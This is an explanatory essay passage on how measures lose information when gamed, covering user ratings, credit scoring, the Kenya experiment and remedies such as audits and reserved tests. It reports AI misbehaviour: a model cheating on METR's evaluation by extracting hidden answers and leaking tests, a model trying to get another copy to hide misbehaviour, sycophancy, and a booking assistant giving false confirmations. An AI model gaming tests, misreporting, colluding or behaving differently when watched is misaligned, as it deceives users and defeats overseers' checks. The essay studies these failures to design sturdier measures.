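User ratings still have value despite these findings. In its account of the failed update, OpenAI wrote that ratings are often a useful signal, and that "a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong". User feedback was also among the evidence the company was monitoring in the days when it decided to withdraw the update. OpenAI gave no figures for how often a rating agrees with an independent judgement of quality, which one would need to calculate how informative ratings are.

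The subject of the conversation seems to matter. Sharma and colleagues found disempowerment potential concentrated in areas such as relationships, lifestyle, health and wellness, and much less in technical work. A user can run a program before rating it, but has no similar way to check an answer about whether her partner is manipulating her. In the booking experiment, the ratings failed because users could not see the error. However, Williams and colleagues cite work by Wen and colleagues in which training on human feedback led models to mislead paid raters about the answers to factual and programming questions.

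Ratings can also be a good guide on average while hiding serious harm to a few people. In the earlier calculation, exploiting 2% of users added one point to overall approval. If another version gave everyone better answers and gained five points, it would still rank first. A company could use ratings to choose the better of these versions, but it would need some other way to find out what happened to the vulnerable users.

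### A test that the tested model can break

An AI system can also influence its score without involving users. In June 2026, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. By cheating, METR means exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer. In another, it put code into its intermediate submissions that revealed the hidden tests METR would use to check the final one.

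The result depends almost entirely on what one does with those attempts.

| Treatment of detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | more than 270 hours | none given |

The range runs from 11.3 hours, which Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* puts roughly level with an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, to 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks.

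None of the three rules gives a reliable answer. Counting cheating as success credits the model with work it did not do. Counting it as failure may understate what the model can do, since it might have solved some of those tasks honestly if there had been no shortcut. Leaving the attempts out removes all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate. METR considers none of the figures a robust measurement. It relied on other test scores that OpenAI had shared, and on the general trend in AI, to judge that the model was not far ahead of its rivals.

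METR believes that how often the model cheats also depends on the wording of the tasks and the prompts in the testing software, so another evaluator could get a different range from the same model.

### How far the theory applies

Williams and colleagues used a form of repeated retraining. They collected ratings of the current model, trained a new one on them, and continued until the ratings stopped rising. By then, the booking assistant was giving false confirmations. As with performative stability, the lack of further improvement on the model's own data did not show that the model was good.

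The GPT-4o update fits what Frankel and Kartik's model predicts when people put more weight on a measure that others can game. But their model assumes that each party's ability to game the measure is fixed. When a company trains an assistant on ratings, every round makes behaviour that earned good ratings more common, whether or not it helped the user. Training can therefore increase this ability as well as reward it, and a formula that holds it constant will underestimate how fast the ratings lose information.

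An assistant's users also have a history, which the basic distribution map ignores. In the A/B test example, users at the start approved of 62% of the candid version's answers, but users who had spent three months with the flattering version approved of only 57.5% of them. A transition map can account for this history, but it still needs a rule for how the population changes, and users also change for reasons of their own. OpenAI noted in 2025 that it was seeing more people ask ChatGPT for deeply personal advice than it had a year earlier. Ratings from one year may therefore be a poor guide to how an assistant affects people in the next.

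A model that can tell it is being tested poses a more basic difficulty. Performative prediction allows a population to respond to a model, but assumes that the model follows the same rule wherever it is used. A language model might behave differently in tests than with users, in which case no amount of test data would show the effects of its use. METR observed GPT-5.6 Sol reasoning about the test environment, and OpenAI reported incidents including attempts to get another copy of the model to conceal evidence of misbehaviour.

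METR was somewhat reassured that the misconduct was so open, because this suggested that OpenAI would also catch something worse. METR said it might worry more about a future model that misbehaved much less in tests, because that model could have learned to avoid detection.

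## How can a measure be designed to stay informative?

In the simple model of gaming, a party's score is q + m·w·g, where q is its natural level and m·w·g is what it gains by gaming. Committing to a lower weight, w, reduces that gain. The other remedies are meant to make gaming harder, to even it out between parties, or to allow for it when interpreting the score.

### Spreading the weight

Suppose a college relies on one exam, with k and w both equal to 1, so that the exam explains half of the variation in applicants' quality. The college then switches to the average of ten exams, each as good a guide to quality as the first and just as easy to game. An extra point on one exam raises the average by a tenth of a point, so applicants add a tenth as many points to each exam by gaming. Gaming then raises the average by a tenth as much as before, the variance it adds falls to a hundredth of what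 it was, and informativeness rises from 0.50 to 0.99. With two exams, informativeness would be 0.80.

This works only if applicants have to game each exam separately. If one tutor can raise all ten marks at once, informativeness stays at 0.50. Using more indicators of poverty can also make it harder to verify who is eligible for benefits. Where officials are corrupt, this can make the targeting worse, according to research by Niehaus and colleagues cited in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020).

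### Features that differ, and a score that hides them

Ball works out how to weight features when some are more exposed to gaming than others. In one of his examples, two features are equally good guides to a borrower's quality, but borrowers differ twice as much in their ability to game the second. The table gives the weights and errors that follow from his equations, where the error is the share of the variation in quality that the bank's estimate misses.

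| What the bank sees or does | Weight on first feature | Weight on second feature | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sees both features, and nobody games | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| Sees only the first feature | 0.453 | none | 0.547 |
| Sees both features | 0.338 | 0.285 | 0.377 |
| Sees only a combined score | 0.350 | 0.273 | 0.376 |
| Sees both and commits to its weights | 0.332 | 0.262 | 0.375 |

Most of the improvement comes from having a second feature, even if some borrowers game it much more than others. More surprisingly, the bank in the fourth row does slightly better by knowing less. An intermediary, such as the company behind the American FICO credit score, sees both features and reports only a total to the bank. It gives the second feature less weight than the bank would like, which discourages borrowers from gaming it, and gives the first feature more weight so that the total is still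 right on average.

If the bank could see both features, it would want weights of 0.335 and 0.289 instead. Borrowers would expect this and game the second feature more, which would lead back to the third row. A bank that sees only the total cannot separate the features, so its best option is to accept the score as it is.

Ball's intermediary generally reduces weights the most, relative to what the bank would choose, on features that people game very unequally and on features that would be accurate without gaming. An accurate feature would normally carry a large weight, which attracts gaming.

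The argument is purely theoretical, and in this example hiding the features lowers the error by less than 0.2%. Hiding them cannot help when there is only one feature, because the bank can then work out the feature from the score. Ball also assumes a single intermediary and leaves open whether competing intermediaries could sustain any of the gain.

### Paying people to game: the Kenya experiment

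To use such weights, a designer has to know how easily people can game each feature. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025), in *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, measured this by paying people to game the features. Their setting resembled digital credit, in which lenders use data on applicants' phone use to decide on small loans. About 27% of Kenyan adults had such a loan at the time.

The researchers worked with the Busara Center, a research organisation in Nairobi, to build an app that recorded more than 1,000 features of phone use, and recruited 1,557 smartphone owners. Financial regulations prevented the researchers from making loans, so the app paid people according to what it inferred about them.

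In some weeks the payment did not depend on phone use, which showed how people normally used their phones. In others the app paid for one randomly chosen behaviour, for example 12 shillings (about 12 US cents) for each incoming call. The number of texts people sent responded 49 times as strongly to payment as the number of people they called during working hours. Someone at the 90th percentile of gaming ability could change behaviour twice as easily as someone at the 10th.

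In the last stage, the app offered up to 1,000 shillings, about $10, to people whose phone use made them look like, say, a high earner. Björkegren and colleagues compared two formulas. The standard one, LASSO, fitted a few features to people's natural behaviour. The robust one chose its weights to minimise

the average of (y − a − w·(x + m·w·g))²

where y is the payment a person should get, x is the natural level of a feature, and a is a constant. (With several features, each has its own weight and its own ease of gaming.) This is the calculation that gave the college its best weight of 0.590, with estimates from the experiment in place of invented numbers. For income, the standard formula deducted 0.4 cents for each text sent. The robust one deducted only 0.1 cents, and it replaced texts received with evening texts, which are more costly to change.

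The app randomly assigned the formulas and randomly selected who saw the details. The table shows the typical payment error, in dollars, across all the characteristics tested.

| Condition | Standard formula | Robust formula |
|---|---|---|
| Natural behaviour | 3.66 | 3.74 |
| Formula kept secret | 3.78 | 3.71 |
| Formula disclosed | 4.64 | 4.13 |

Disclosing the standard formula raised its error by 23%. When participants could see the formula, the robust version's error was 11% lower than the standard version's. A policymaker who replaced a secret standard formula with a disclosed robust one would therefore have seen error rise by only 9.3%. In the income challenge alone, the errors were $3.68 and $3.48, a difference that could be due to chance. The estimated model overstated the danger, predicting an error of $7.78 for the disclosed standard formula.

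Phone use was a poor predictor of income to begin with, explaining about 3% of the variation. A rough calculation puts the error from paying everyone the same amount in the income challenge at about $3.60, between the errors of the two disclosed formulas. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a designer can anticipate gaming and reduce its effects, but it is not good evidence that a robust formula can make a weak measure informative.

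The method is also expensive, and people may later find tricks that nobody used during the experiment. To reduce that risk, the researchers held focus groups to look for the most effective tricks and discussed with every participant how to change each behaviour. In the 2020 version of the paper, Björkegren and colleagues tried a cheaper method. They asked 177 people, including academics, field staff and online workers, to guess how much participants would change each behaviour. The difficulty of gaming implied by these guesses had a correlation of 0.75 with the measured difficulty, although the guesses made gaming look too easy.

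Rough estimates of the costs may be good enough. In a simulation designed to show how standard methods can fail, the robust formula had an error of 1.9 when it used the correct costs. Its error was 10.8 when the estimates were double the true costs and left out how one behaviour affects another. The standard formula had an error of almost 4,000.

### Noise and audits

Ball shows that adding random noise to a score makes decisions less accurate in his model and does not reduce gaming. This is because people who care only about the average result respond to the average weight on each feature, which the noise does not change. People who dislike risk might game less if the weights themselves were random.

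Setting a cutoff at random could keep people from knowing what score to aim for. If Colombia had drawn its poverty cutoff at random between 42 and 52 after the interviews, no official could have known that a score of 47 was low enough to qualify a family for insurance. But an official who could write down any number could have written 40, which was below every possible cutoff. Depending on the draw, families with a score of 46 could also have been denied insurance, or families with a score of 50 could have received it.

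Random audits change the incentive more directly. Suppose an audit reveals a party's natural level and carries a penalty of F for each false point. If the chance of an audit is p, each false point is worth an average of w − p·F instead of w. If w = 1 and F = 10, auditing one party in 20 halves the value of a false point, which raises informativeness from 0.50 to 0.80 when k = 1. Auditing one party in 10 removes the incentive.

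That calculation assumes that the auditor can recognise a false point. An auditor can check an ambulance's reported time against the call log, but cannot tell how much of a pupil's mark came from coaching. Repeated checks may also teach people what inspectors look for. Björkegren and colleagues cite a study of Chile's ban on selling an endangered fish, in which more enforcement could help vendors learn the inspectors' rule and evade it better.

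### Why secrecy wears off

Secrecy protected the standard formula in Kenya because participants who had to guess how to look rich often made the wrong changes. Among participants who did not see a formula, only 38.5% of the estimated changes in behaviour were in the direction the formula rewarded, compared with 75.4% among those who did.

But these participants had only a week at a time to respond, with a few dollars at stake. Björkegren and colleagues repeat a Bloomberg report about a man who studied a digital lender's approvals for several months, using 30 SIM cards to generate data. Once he had worked out the algorithm, he took $30,000 in one day and disappeared. A secret formula can therefore seem reliable and then fail suddenly.

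Leaking a secret formula to some people can make scores less informative than publishing it to everyone. Suppose every applicant to a college could add 20 points by following a published formula. All the scores would rise equally and the college would lose no information. Now suppose the college keeps the formula secret, but half of the applicants find it out and add 20 points. If natural levels have a variance of 100 and knowing the formula is unrelated to quality, informativeness falls from 1 to 0.50. Ball raises this possibility without modelling it, noting that secrecy could improve accuracy if it discouraged everyone equally, but reduce it if people held different beliefs about the rule.

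Secrecy also conflicts with demands for explanation. European data-protection law requires organisations to give people "meaningful information about the logic" of automated decisions about them. A lender that still prefers secrecy could use a robust formula in case it leaks. In Kenya, this would have had no noticeable disadvantage while the formula stayed secret.

### A measure that nobody uses for rewards

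The NAEP tests and Colombia's household surveys revealed inflation because nobody gained by distorting them. A government can create such a check by giving a random sample of pupils a second test with no rewards attached to the results. But it is difficult to use the results without giving schools a reason to game them.

Suppose a school scores 80 on the official test and 70 on the reserved one. If an inspector subtracts this school's 10 points of inflation, its corrected score is 70. That score depends only on the reserved test, so the school will start preparing for that test. If the inspector instead subtracts the average inflation across 1,000 schools, each school's reserved score has only a thousandth as much effect on its own correction, so the school has almost no reason to game the reserved test. But this correction doesn't remove differences in inflation between schools.

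The reserved test can still help with unequal inflation by showing how much inflation varies between schools. The government can use this to estimate k and work out how much weight to give the official test. Officials will be tempted to reward schools for their reserved test scores too, because people soon come to trust those scores most. Once one agency does this, no one else can rely on the reserved test to check the official one.

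### What the remedies cost the people being measured

In the simple model, a party spends ½·m·w²·g of effort on gaming. Because w is squared, lowering the weight from the stable 0.682 to the best 0.590 saves the college's applicants about a quarter of that effort. Ball finds the same pattern with several features, where committing to lower weights makes decisions more accurate and saves people effort on average, though people who are very good at gaming may be worse off.

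Cutoffs work differently, because a lender usually guards against gaming by raising the cutoff. If everyone could add 40 points, the hypothetical lender that wants natural scores above 600 could sort borrowers perfectly with a cutoff of 640. But if half of them can add only 20, two borrowers who both have natural scores of 610 and would both repay can get different results. One adds 30 points and gets the loan, while the other can reach only 630 and does not. At a cutoff of 620, every good borrower could qualify, but so could bad ones with natural scores as low as 580.

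Smitha Milli and colleagues showed in 2019 that, in general, a rule that guards better against gaming also puts a greater social burden on qualified people. The burden can fall most heavily on disadvantaged groups. Podimata notes that some people may be less able to adapt because changing their features is harder for them or because they understand the rule less well. Keeping the rule secret is likely to widen the gap in understanding.

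The method used in Kenya lets a designer count this wasted effort as part of the error to minimise. But Björkegren and colleagues point out that a firm interested only in its own results may be satisfied with a test that everyone spends effort gaming.

### Which remedies suit an AI system trained on feedback?

Hiding the formula offers little protection against a system that learns from ratings, because training finds by trial and error whatever raises the score. Nobody told the booking assistant in Williams and colleagues' experiments how its simulated users chose their ratings. Noise in individual ratings is unlikely to help either, since much of it cancels out over thousands of conversations.

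In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, flattery raised ratings, trust and the intention to return, so averaging the three measures would not have exposed it. A company would do better to add a check that flattery cannot affect, such as whether a booking went through.

The Kenya method is harder to apply to AI systems. It assumes that people's ability to game a measure stays the same between the experiment and the use of the formula, but each round of training can make an AI system better at gaming. A company could still borrow the first part of the method by training copies of a model on one measure at a time and checking how far each score rises without any improvement that independent reviewers can detect.

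Audits have a similar weakness if their results feed back into training. In the booking experiment, filtering the training data only replaced one kind of manipulation with another.

A reserved measure carries over more easily. A company might ask a random sample of users how its advice had turned out a month after they received it, and keep the answers out of both training and release decisions. Using the answers to choose which version to release would also be a form of selection, which can favour versions that change their users, as in Krueger and colleagues' simulations. The choice would also depend partly on luck. If a company tests 20 equally good versions on a measure with a random error of 1 point (one standard deviation), the winner should score about 1.9 points above the average through luck alone.

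However, a measure with no role in release decisions cannot prevent a bad release. OpenAI, for example, needed a sycophancy test that could have stopped its failed update of April 2025. A company therefore needs at least two measures, one that can block a release and another that it uses only to check whether the first still works.

Keeping a test out of training may not be enough, since GPT-5.6 Sol cheated even in METR's independent evaluation. Outcomes that arise weeks after a conversation are harder for a model to tamper with while it is working, but it can still affect what users report about them. So for at least some of the sample, the company would have to check facts that do not depend on the user's opinion, such as whether the airline has a booking in her name.
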